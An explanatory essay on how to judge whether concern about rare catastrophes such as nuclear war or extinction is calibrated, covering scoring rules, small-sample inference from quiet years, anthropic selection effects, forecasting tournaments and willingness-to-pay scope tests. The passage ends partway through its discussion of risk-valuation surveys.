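# How to judge whether concern about catastrophes is calibrated when their true probabilities are unknown

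## What does it mean for concern about a catastrophe to be calibrated?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. Meteorologists use it to check rain forecasts, and psychologists use it to study overconfidence. People also speak more loosely of "calibrated" concern about catastrophes, meaning rare events with very large losses, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or, in the worst case, human extinction. Nobody knows the true probabilities of these events, so anyone who tries to correct public concern about them can't check directly whether it has moved the right way.

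Suppose a woman puts the chance of nuclear war in the next fifty years at 1%. After a lecture on the subject, she puts it at 10%, sleeps badly for a week and sets up a monthly donation to a disarmament charity. A lecture full of false claims could have had the same effects, so her taking the danger more seriously doesn't show that her judgment improved, though the lecturer will probably think it did. The obvious test is whether her new estimate is closer to the true probability than her old one, but no one knows the true probability.

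### Calibration takes many forecasts

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the experiments up to that time, formally defines a judge as calibrated if, over the long run, of all the propositions to which she assigns a given probability, the share that are true equals that probability.

Suppose the woman makes 100 forecasts over several years, on unconnected subjects, and gives each event a 10% chance. She is calibrated at 10% if about 10 of the events happen. The count need not be exactly 10, because it varies by chance. If every event really had a 10% chance and none affected the others, the count would be from 4 to 16 about 97% of the time. So 13 events would be no reason to doubt her, but 30 would show that her figure was too low.

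The definition can't be used to judge a single forecast. In a group of one, the share of events that happen is either 0% or 100%, so a forecast of 10%, or any other number in between, can't match it. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a rating of .7 isn't invalidated when the proposition turns out to be false, but if only 25 out of 10,000 propositions rated at .7 turn out to be true, something is wrong with the ratings.

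A single outcome gives a little information. A nuclear war would favour the woman's 10% over her earlier 1% by ten to one. Fifty years of peace would favour the 1%, but only by 99 to 90, so it would barely distinguish the two estimates. Neither outcome would make her a calibrated or a miscalibrated judge.

A "true probability" may not exist at all. On the subjective view, which Lichtenstein and colleagues take from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a degree of belief, and there is no correct value for it to match. Rain forecasts can still be scored against the rain gauge afterwards, whatever one thinks probabilities are. Someone who holds the subjective view can read "the true probability" as shorthand for the number that a very well-informed and careful judge would give.

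The woman's record on ordinary questions might be a little evidence of how far to trust her answer on nuclear war. The 1976 review found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were overconfident. In some tasks, people gave ranges for unknown quantities that should have been wide enough for only 2% of the true values to fall outside them. In practice 20 to 50% did, which is 10 to 25 times as many. This is a good reason not to take small stated probabilities at face value, but it doesn't show whether people's figures for wars and pandemics are too low, because those are different questions.

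The choice of questions also affects the result. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about "deceptive" questions, which most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If a short test has too many of these, even careful people look overconfident.

### Telling greater risks from smaller ones

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination, which Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, define as consistently giving larger probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. When there are no outcomes to check, the nearest equivalent is rating greater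 risks higher than smaller ones, however high or low the ratings are overall.

The usual way to measure both qualities together is to score a whole group of forecasts. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, describes the standard approach to unique events in these terms: score a set of judgments by their distance from 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not). The Brier score, which dates from 1950, takes the squared distance and averages it. Zero is perfect and higher is worse. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out for events that either happen or don't:

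$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-y_t)^2=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

On the left, *p* is the probability stated for each of *N* events, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On the right, the forecasts are grouped by their stated probability *P*. Each group has *n* forecasts, and *f* with a subscript is the share of its events that happened, while *f* without one is the share for all events. Miscalibration is the gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, group by group. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better. Resolution measures discrimination, which is how far the groups' shares differ from the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on how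 common the events are, which the forecaster can't change.

Suppose three people estimate the chance of a flood next year in each of 100 towns, and ten of the towns flood. Ruth says 10% for every town. Tom says 40% for 20 riverside towns, of which 8 flood, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 flood. Ines says 60% for the same riverside towns and 22.5% for the rest, which is 20 percentage points higher than Tom for every town.

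| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Ines | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1075 |

Ines clearly knows more about floods than Ruth, who can't tell a riverside town from one on a hill, but Ines scores worse. Subtracting 20 points from each of Ines's answers would turn them into Tom's, whereas no such correction would help Ruth tell the towns apart. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert say that a statistician can in principle always correct reliability after the fact, but can't add resolution that way. Siegert shows that the terms are differences between scores, as the table illustrates. Ines's miscalibration is her score minus Tom's, because Tom's answers are hers after correction. The resolution that Tom and Ines share is Ruth's score minus Tom's, because Ruth gives everything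 the average.

A lecture can turn a Tom into an Ines by making him add 20 points to every answer. This leaves him more alarmed and with a worse score, but no better at telling one danger from another. The difference between the level of a person's answers and their slope therefore matters a great deal when someone claims to have improved people's concern.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that, on average, a person gets the best score by reporting what she believes. *Accuracy and Calibration*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, states that each probability "expects itself to be most accurate". If the woman believes 10% and says 10%, she expects a score of 0.09. If she believes 10% but says 30% to get people's attention, she expects 0.13, which is worse because lower scores are better.

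This approach works best for events like rain, because the standard decomposition needs repeated forecasts of one kind of event, as Merkle and Hartman point out. They worked with data from a four-year forecasting tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, whose questions ranged from elections to disease outbreaks. Unlike a base rate of rainy days, a base rate for "the first answer listed" across hundreds of unrelated questions is meaningless, and the calibration figures change depending on which answer happens to come first. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging over the possible ways of grouping the answers, which is sensible but still requires questions whose outcomes become known.

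Rarity makes forecasts harder to judge even when outcomes are known. Suppose a class of disasters occurs once in a thousand cases. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% each time gets an average Brier score of 0.000999, while one who says the disaster is impossible gets 0.001, so the score barely separates a sound estimate from flat denial. A logarithmic score, which is also proper, does separate them by giving a 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only once the event happens.

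### Estimate, worry and readiness to act

The woman's concern after the lecture has three parts: a probability estimate (10%), a feeling of worry (the bad nights) and a readiness to act or pay (the donation). Each can change without the others. She might keep her estimate but get used to the fear, or give to the charity because a friend asked.

Of the three, only the estimate is a claim about the world. The event will either happen or not, and over many such events her estimates can be accurate or inaccurate. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, reports the usual argument for this distinction, which is that beliefs can be true of the world but desires and preferences cannot. The argument is about preferences, but it seems to apply also to a sleepless night and a bank transfer, since these may rest on a false belief without being false themselves.

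People's actions matter as well as their estimates, because an error in an estimate does harm through the actions it leads to. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) starts by observing that people respond to the hazards they perceive, so faulty perceptions are likely to misdirect efforts at protection.

Worry and action can still be excessive or insufficient, but only relative to a rule about what they should follow. The common rule is that they should follow probability times harm. Under it, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths deserves the same concern as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a hundred million deaths, since both come to a thousand expected deaths. The idea goes back at least to the Port-Royal *Logic*, a seventeenth-century handbook by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, which says that judging whether events will come to pass "regulates our hopes and our fears".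 The book criticises people, such as buyers of lottery tickets, who look only at the size of a gain or a harm and forget to ask how likely it is.

Calling a level of worry "proportionate" assumes this rule, which is a value judgment that no record of outcomes could confirm. The rule assumes that all the harms fit on one scale and that a hundred million deaths are exactly a hundred times as bad as a million. Someone who sees a special loss in the end of humanity, beyond the deaths, would deny the second assumption. Worry also has no natural unit. We can ask whether the woman fears nuclear war more than a flood, but it is much less clear what it would mean for her to fear it forty times as much.

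Willingness to pay can be measured in money, but a donation should depend on how much expected harm it removes. Someone who thinks that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening, and that her donation won't change that, can give nothing without making a mistake. The size of a donation is therefore poor evidence of whether the donor's probability estimate is high or low.

### Coherence, correspondence and goals

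There is almost no way to test judgments about nuclear war against outcomes, but we can still check whether the woman's judgments agree with each other. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond built a general scheme on this distinction. He used "correspondence" for the fit between a judgment and the fact it is about, and "coherence" for the fit among a person's judgments. In *Introduction to the special issue*, which opens a set of papers on the scheme, Dunwoody (2009) quotes Hammond's 1996 remark that coherence researchers may work where "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact".

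If the woman says 10% for a nuclear war in the next fifty years and 5% for one in the next hundred, at least one answer is wrong, because the longer period contains the shorter. We can tell this without waiting to see whether a war happens. But coherent answers can also be wrong. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, borrows an example from Jonathan Baron: a person who gives a coin a .90 chance of heads and a .10 chance of tails is coherent but wrong about the coin. Similarly, the woman could answer 10% and 15%, or 0.001% and 0.002%, and be coherent in both cases. Perfectly calibrated judgments, however, would have to be coherent. Experiments can test how closely coherence and accuracy are related in practice, and Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*,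 found a positive link among people judging poker hands.

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian (someone who holds consistent probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability) always expects to be well calibrated. She would expect this even if her forecasts were terrible, so her confidence in her own calibration shouldn't count as evidence for it.

Hammond argued more broadly that how good human judgment looks depends on which test a researcher picks. Dunwoody's example is base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is in general when given a description of a particular case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people word problems about whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer and compared their answers with Bayes's theorem. Changing the base rates had little effect on the answers, so people seemed irrational by that test.

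Dunwoody and two co-authors later tested the same tendency in a simulated environment, where subjects earned a point for each correct prediction. After 200 rounds with feedback, subjects who had seen a stable base rate followed it in 56% of their choices, compared with 37% for those whose base rate had kept shifting, although relying on it had been equally rewarding over the long run in both conditions. When the experimenters made one source of information 10% more rewarding, subjects moved to it, even if it was the less consistent source. They then appeared to have learned what predicts events. This is persuasive support for Hammond, but the learning was possible only because the experimenters had built an environment that gave subjects hundreds of outcomes.

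Dunwoody thinks Hammond's scheme leaves out a third test. The three main philosophical theories of truth are coherence, correspondence and pragmatism, and under pragmatism a belief is true if it is useful. The pragmatic test of a judgment is whether it helps the person reach her goals. This test can favour inaccurate beliefs when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Dunwoody cites evolutionary psychologists who argue that men overestimate women's sexual interest in them because, over evolutionary time, a missed opportunity harmed men's reproductive success more than a rejection did. Someone might similarly defend an inflated fear of nuclear war by arguing that a false alarm does less harm than a war.

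The proposal has some merit, since people form judgments in order to act. But it is a risky way to test a lecture, because the result depends on whose goals count. If the charity's goals count, any exaggeration that brings in donations is a success. If the woman's own goals count, and she wants to help prevent a war, she can't observe whether her donation helped, just as she couldn't observe the true probability.

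Both of Hammond's terms have changed meaning since he introduced them. Polonioli complains that some researchers now use "coherence" for conformity with almost any formal standard, and that "correspondence" now also covers speed, economy of effort, reproductive fitness and successful dealings with other people. As a result, readers can no longer tell which sense a paper intends. Philosophers also use "coherence" in "a bewildering variety of ways", as Worsnip writes in *Coherence*. Polonioli would drop both terms and ask instead whether a person follows the relevant rules and whether she achieves her goals.

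That broader sense may suit general arguments about rationality, but it works badly for catastrophes because it makes accuracy one goal among several, alongside motivation and peace of mind. Somebody judging the lecture needs to keep these goals separate. Hammond's narrow senses do this better. Coherence is agreement among a person's own judgments and with the rules of probability, and correspondence is agreement between those judgments and something outside them.

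Coherence and correspondence are harder to tell apart when the woman's 10% matches what most specialists say. Dunwoody would count agreement with other people's accepted beliefs as a kind of coherence, which he calls interpersonal. Others would call it correspondence, since the specialists' figure comes from outside her own mind. Calling it correspondence is convenient and does no harm as long as one remembers that the specialists' figure is also a judgment and could be wrong.

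## Why can the record of past events not settle the matter?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The roughly 80 years without one favour the woman's earlier estimate of 1% over the 10% she gave after the lecture, but only very slightly.

### What quiet years can rule out

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance *p* of happening every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use this formula in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* to show how fast small risks add up. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century.

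We can also work backwards and ask which yearly rates would make a long quiet run surprising. By the usual standard, a run is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The rate that gives exactly 5% is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 80 years without a nuclear war, the bound is 3.7% a year, so the record excludes only rates higher than that. This is a very weak result, because a rate of 3.7% a year would mean an 85% chance of nuclear war in the next fifty years. Both of the woman's figures are far below that.

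Comparing her figures directly doesn't help much either. A 1% chance over fifty years is about 0.02% a year, and 10% is about 0.21% a year. The chance of eighty years without a catastrophe is 98% at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one. If she thought the two rates equally plausible before looking at the record, she should now give the lower one a 54% probability.

The waiting times for better evidence are very long. Take a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, which over fifty years come to about 5% and 0.5%. Suppose we want the record to be 20 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one, which is a fairly ordinary standard of evidence. The number of quiet years we need is

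$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.9999/0.999)}\approx 3{,}300$$

Eighty years without a catastrophic war barely help to distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. They favour the lower rate by a ratio of only 1.07 to 1. For that ratio to reach 20 to 1, the unbroken record would have to start around 1300 BC. A single year with such a war would favour the higher rate by ten to one, and it would take more than 2,500 quiet years to cancel that out.

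How confident we should be that the true rate is below 3.7% depends partly on what we believed before seeing the record, so the 95% bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that it is. The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the same point about medical tests in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). If fewer than 1% of people with a disease test negative, a negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who seemed almost certain to have the disease before the test may well have it anyway.

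When the record is short, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who begins by treating every yearly rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely should, after 80 years without nuclear war, put the chance of one in the next fifty at 38%. Someone who instead treats each tenfold range between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 as equally likely, so that a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, should put it at about 7%. Both starting assumptions seem open-minded, and neither person has made an arithmetic mistake.

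All these figures assume a constant rate, which makes the record look more informative than it is. The number of warheads, the number of countries that have them and the quality of the warning systems have all changed since 1945. If only the 35 years since the end of the Cold War are relevant to the future, the upper bound rises to about 8% a year.

### Scoring very small probabilities

Scoring people's forecasts doesn't solve the problem of having too few events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1%, and another puts it at 0.001%, a thousand times lower. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will differ very little. The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't, where *f* is the forecast. Lower is better on both scores.

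| Forecast | Brier, quiet year | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, quiet year | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01005 | 4.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0000000001 | 0.99998 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |

In a year without a catastrophe, the two Brier scores differ by 0.0001. On an ordinary question, such as an election, a forecaster who says 70% instead of 60% for the winner improves her score by 0.07, or 700 times as much. Ordinary questions therefore almost entirely determine the ranking in a tournament that mixes them with questions about catastrophes. The logarithmic score does somewhat better, since the difference in a year without a catastrophe is about a fifteenth of the gain from the election forecast, but it still takes a catastrophe to separate the two forecasters clearly.

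The two rules can also rank the forecasters differently. Suppose that the real rate is 0.3% a year. The forecaster who said 1% is about three times too high, and the one who said 0.001% is 300 times too low. Over a very long run, the 0.001% forecaster would get the better Brier score, because 0.001% is fewer percentage points away from 0.3%. The 1% forecaster would get the better logarithmic score. Both rules are proper, but they treat errors in small probabilities very differently. The logarithmic score is the more sensible choice for catastrophes, where an estimate 300 times too low could mean ignoring a serious danger.

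Neither scoring rule can recover a distinction that the forecasters could not express. Tetlock and his co-authors analysed forecasts that experts and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. The researchers had asked people to answer zero if they felt a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who believed 4% and someone who believed one in a million would both have answered zero. Tetlock and his co-authors changed every zero to 1% before applying the logarithmic score, to avoid infinite penalties. They acknowledge that a finer scale would have been better.

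### Choosing what to count

The count of zero nuclear wars in 80 years depends on which events and years are included. Another count could cover every year in which nuclear weapons have existed, from 1945 to 2026. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, so that count gives one year with a nuclear attack out of 82. That is a rate of 1.2% a year, or about a 46% chance of at least one such year in fifty. A critic could reply that 1945 was different because no other country had the bomb and could strike back. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, gives no nuclear attacks.

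Any event belongs to many groups of similar events, the frequency differs from group to group, and the data don't show which group is the right one. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Tetlock and his co-authors write that nuclear war has a base rate of zero, presumably not counting the bombings of 1945. They are more explicit about the choice of group when they discuss the spread of nuclear weapons. For the 1988 study, they listed 21 countries that might plausibly declare themselves nuclear powers, and three of them (India, Pakistan and North Korea), or 14%, did so within 25 years. If they had included all the world's 200 or so countries, Iceland and Fiji among them, the figure would have been 1.5%, which is equally correct.

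Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a spectrum of how reliably past events can be used to estimate the probability of future ones. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to the next one. For car accidents, the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer looks at, which is good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder. The paper quotes Tetlock on the possibility of Greece leaving the euro, which could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence is at the far end of the spectrum. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these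 comparisons bears on the main uncertainties.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can get a usable probability from past cases here. Tetlock is more hopeful, and argues that even the collapse of the Soviet Union belonged to wider classes of events from which a forecaster could have learned something. They disagree partly about what the probability is for. A poor reference class can still give someone making a private decision a rough starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government could use it to justify a costly policy to people who would have chosen a different class, and a range from 1% to 50% is little help for that.

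### Survivors and their history

Human extinction raises a further problem, because nobody could find it in their own past. Any history that people can examine might therefore make the world look safer than it is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security", since observers always live in places that have escaped destruction. To avoid this bias, they used the date when the Earth formed. If catastrophes that sterilise planets were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they derived an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years.

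Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, quantify the effect. If 2,000 planets like ours each had a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given million years, and people had a 10% chance of surviving one, about 1,000 planets would have the eruption and people would survive on about 100 of them. People would also survive on the 1,000 planets without an eruption. Of the 1,100 inhabited planets, only 100, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors would find.

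If *P* is the chance of the eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving it, this ratio is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares, insofar as those estimates rely on evidence from the Earth. Evidence from elsewhere, such as other galaxies, would reduce the bias.

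Thomas thinks this is a mistake. The factor of 5.5 applies when survivors already know the chance of an eruption and want to work out what they should expect to see, but people with a geological record know what they see and want to find the chance.

Suppose Jack lives on a planet where people have survived 11 periods, one of which had an eruption. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Given that people survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that worried Ćirković and his co-authors. But survival is also evidence, because people were about 280 times as likely to get through all 11 periods if the chance was 1 in 11. Together, the two facts favour 1 in 11, the frequency Jack observed, by about 72 to 1.

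Once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that people survived them all depends only on how deadly eruptions are, not on how common they are. So survival gives Jack no further evidence about the chance of an eruption. Thomas supports this with a character called Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have looked at the Earth and found that an eruption had killed everyone, whereas Jack couldn't have. But they both see the same record, and it would be odd if they had to draw different conclusions from it.

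The weak point, as Thomas acknowledges, is his assumption that we should reason about eruptions as we do about coin tosses, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. Some theories about how to reason from one's own existence reject this assumption, including some that support the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. Thomas replies that it would be strange if we couldn't estimate a coin's bias without knowing how the tosses affect the future population. This seems right, and on balance his argument is the stronger one.

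If he is right, the long record of natural hazards is valuable evidence. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and by the 3/*n* rule this excludes natural extinction rates above about 1 in 67,000 a year. But that record contains almost no years with nuclear weapons and even fewer with engineered viruses, so for those dangers it is short whether or not it is biased. The selection effect also matters less for nuclear war than it first seems, because a war that most people survived would leave many witnesses. In the volcanic example, the factor falls from 5.5 to 1.06 if the chance of survival is 90%.

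### Can short-run skill stand in for long-run accuracy?

If we can't check someone's estimate of a catastrophe, perhaps we can judge her by her estimates of other things, as we do with doctors and mechanics, but we would have to find out whether people who are good at short-run questions are also good at long-run ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the problem as slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

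The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as nuclear war or pandemics, or superforecasters, who have an exceptional record on short-run questions. They made forecasts on 172 questions, ranging from near-term events to the risk of human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

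Superforecasters and experts in the tournament were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but there were some large differences between subjects. Experts did better on AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures, superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to what happened and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters were closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with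 median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A tie over 38 questions is therefore poor evidence that the two groups would be equally reliable on any particular danger.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The tournament therefore had the same scoring problem. A rule that always predicts no change will score very well until the year of the catastrophe, but it would be a terrible guide to how much we should worry about one.

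The most important finding for the woman is that people who were more accurate about the short run did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Given this result, nobody can use the tournament to argue that the best forecasters think extinction is unlikely and so the alarmed participants must be wrong, or to argue the opposite. But short-run skill may still help with long-run questions. The correlation was between short-run accuracy and people's views of the long-run risks, and the accuracy of those views is still unknown because it is not yet 2100. Good short-run forecasters might turn out to be more accurate about extinction too, if skill helped them avoid both exaggeration and complacency instead of pushing them all in one direction.

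The test was also rather weak. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes correlations harder to detect. If chance accounted for three quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest that would be significant even if all 169 people had answered everything. Most participants were also skilled or knowledgeable to begin with, so the study provides little evidence about how the general public's accuracy relates to its fears.

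More questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of extinction. Meanwhile, it has also begun to rely on the short-run skill of AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which these models estimate the chances of catastrophes, and gives as one reason that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters. That accuracy was measured on questions with known answers. Researchers still have to learn how far this success declines on less traditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

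The only direct test of long-range skill is to keep old forecasts and wait. Tetlock and his colleagues did this with forecasts from 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other people about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage in forecasting border changes, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead. Short-range skill may therefore carry over to long-range forecasts in some subjects, but the groups were small, with only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers also chose kinds of event that were neither very common nor very rare, with base rates between 5% and 25% over 25 years.

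The researchers also found that the experts' advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear war had happened before 2022. In 1997 they had also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, and the final scores for that question are due in 2097.

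## Should concern grow in step with the size of the risk?

Researchers can test whether people would pay more to prevent a large danger than a small one by describing two dangers, stating the size of each, and comparing the responses. Because they choose the sizes themselves, they don't need to know the true probability of any catastrophe or wait decades to see whether one happens.

Economists study this question with scope tests, usually in contingent valuation surveys, which describe a product or programme, state how far it would reduce a risk, and ask people what they would pay for it. *Sensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* (Sund, 2009) distinguishes a weak standard from a strong one. People meet the weak standard if they would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, and the strong standard if the amount is almost proportional to the reduction, so that they would pay about twice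 as much for a reduction twice as large.

An ordinary donation reveals little about what the donor believes. In scope tests, researchers avoid this problem by telling people how much harm their money will prevent. These tests work less well for worry because worry has no natural unit, so only the weak standard applies to it.

### Why payment should be nearly proportional

The weak standard is easy to defend. If a woman would pay $500 to lower her chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, she should pay more to lower it by 2 in 10,000. It isn't obvious that she should pay $1,000, but James Hammitt, an economist at Harvard, argues in a 2000 essay in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* that she should pay very nearly that much.

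Let *p* be her chance of dying this year and *w* her income. The income has a value of *u*ₐ(*w*) to her if she lives and a lower value of *u*_d(*w*) if she dies, when it can still go to her family. In the standard model she cares about the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU=(1-p)\,u_a(w)+p\,u_d(w)$$

Now suppose she can buy a tiny reduction in *p*. The most she would pay for each unit of risk is the amount that leaves this average unchanged:

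$$V=\frac{u_a(w)-u_d(w)}{(1-p)\,u_a'(w)+p\,u_d'(w)}$$

The numerator is how much better it is for her to live than to die, and the denominator is the average value to her of one more dollar. Economists call *V* the value per statistical life. If *V* is $5 million, 10,000 people like her would each pay $500 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death.

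She would pay roughly *V* times the reduction for a small reduction in risk. Her payment would be exactly proportional if *V* were constant, but *V* falls slightly as she buys more safety, for two reasons. She has less money left, so she values each remaining dollar more. She is also more likely to live, and a dollar is usually worth more to a living person than to her estate.

Hammitt works out how much this matters for someone with an income of $40,000, a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year and a *V* of $5 million. He assumes that *V* falls by at most 1% when income falls by 1%, the high end of the estimates he reviews. She would pay about $494 to $500 to reduce her risk by 1 in 10,000, and about $975 to $1,000 to reduce it by 2 in 10,000. So she should pay at least 1.95 times as much for twice the reduction.

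Andersson and Svensson (2007) give another example in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, using specific formulas for the value of money in life and in death. They compare two reductions in the risk of death, one 2.5 times as large as the other. The payment for the larger reduction is 2.498 times the payment for the smaller one when the starting risk is low, and 2.453 times when it is 1%, which is high for a yearly risk of death.

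Willingness to pay stops being proportional to the reduction in risk when the payments are large compared with income. At $5 million per unit of risk, the woman in Hammitt's example would have to pay $250,000, which she doesn't have, to lower her chance of dying by five percentage points. The strong standard therefore suits small reductions in risk, such as a 1 in 10,000 reduction in the chance of dying in a war, but would be unreasonable for the complete removal of a danger that she thinks has a 10% chance of killing her.

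### What people offer

Hammitt and John Graham searched for all surveys published since 1980 that asked people to pay for a stated reduction in a health risk. They found 25, of which only 14 gave any information about how payment varied with the size of the reduction. Six of the eight surveys about the risk of death met the weak standard, meaning that people paid significantly more for larger reductions. Five of the six about illness or injury also met it. None of the 14 met the strong standard, because payment always rose much less than in proportion to the reduction.

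In one of the surveys, from 1985, Michael Jones-Lee and two co-authors asked British people what they would pay for a safer bus on a trip abroad. The chance of dying on the trip was 8 in 100,000, and one safer bus would reduce it by 4 in 100,000 and another by 7 in 100,000. The larger reduction was 1.75 times the smaller, but the average amount people would pay for it was only 1.13 times as much (£155 compared with £137). The researchers asked each person about both buses, and 42% gave the same amount for each. Another 8% offered more for the smaller reduction.

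If people will pay only slightly more for a larger reduction in risk, a government can't use those payments to put a value on safety. The £137 implies a value per statistical life of £3.4 million and the £155 implies £2.2 million, so the value depends on which reduction the researchers asked about.

One possible explanation is that people don't grasp numbers such as 4 in 100,000. Hammitt and Graham had tried to help by comparing probabilities with minutes in a year, so that a risk of 20 in 100,000 corresponded to 105 minutes. This made no difference to how closely payments followed the size of the reduction. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, later had more success with pictures.

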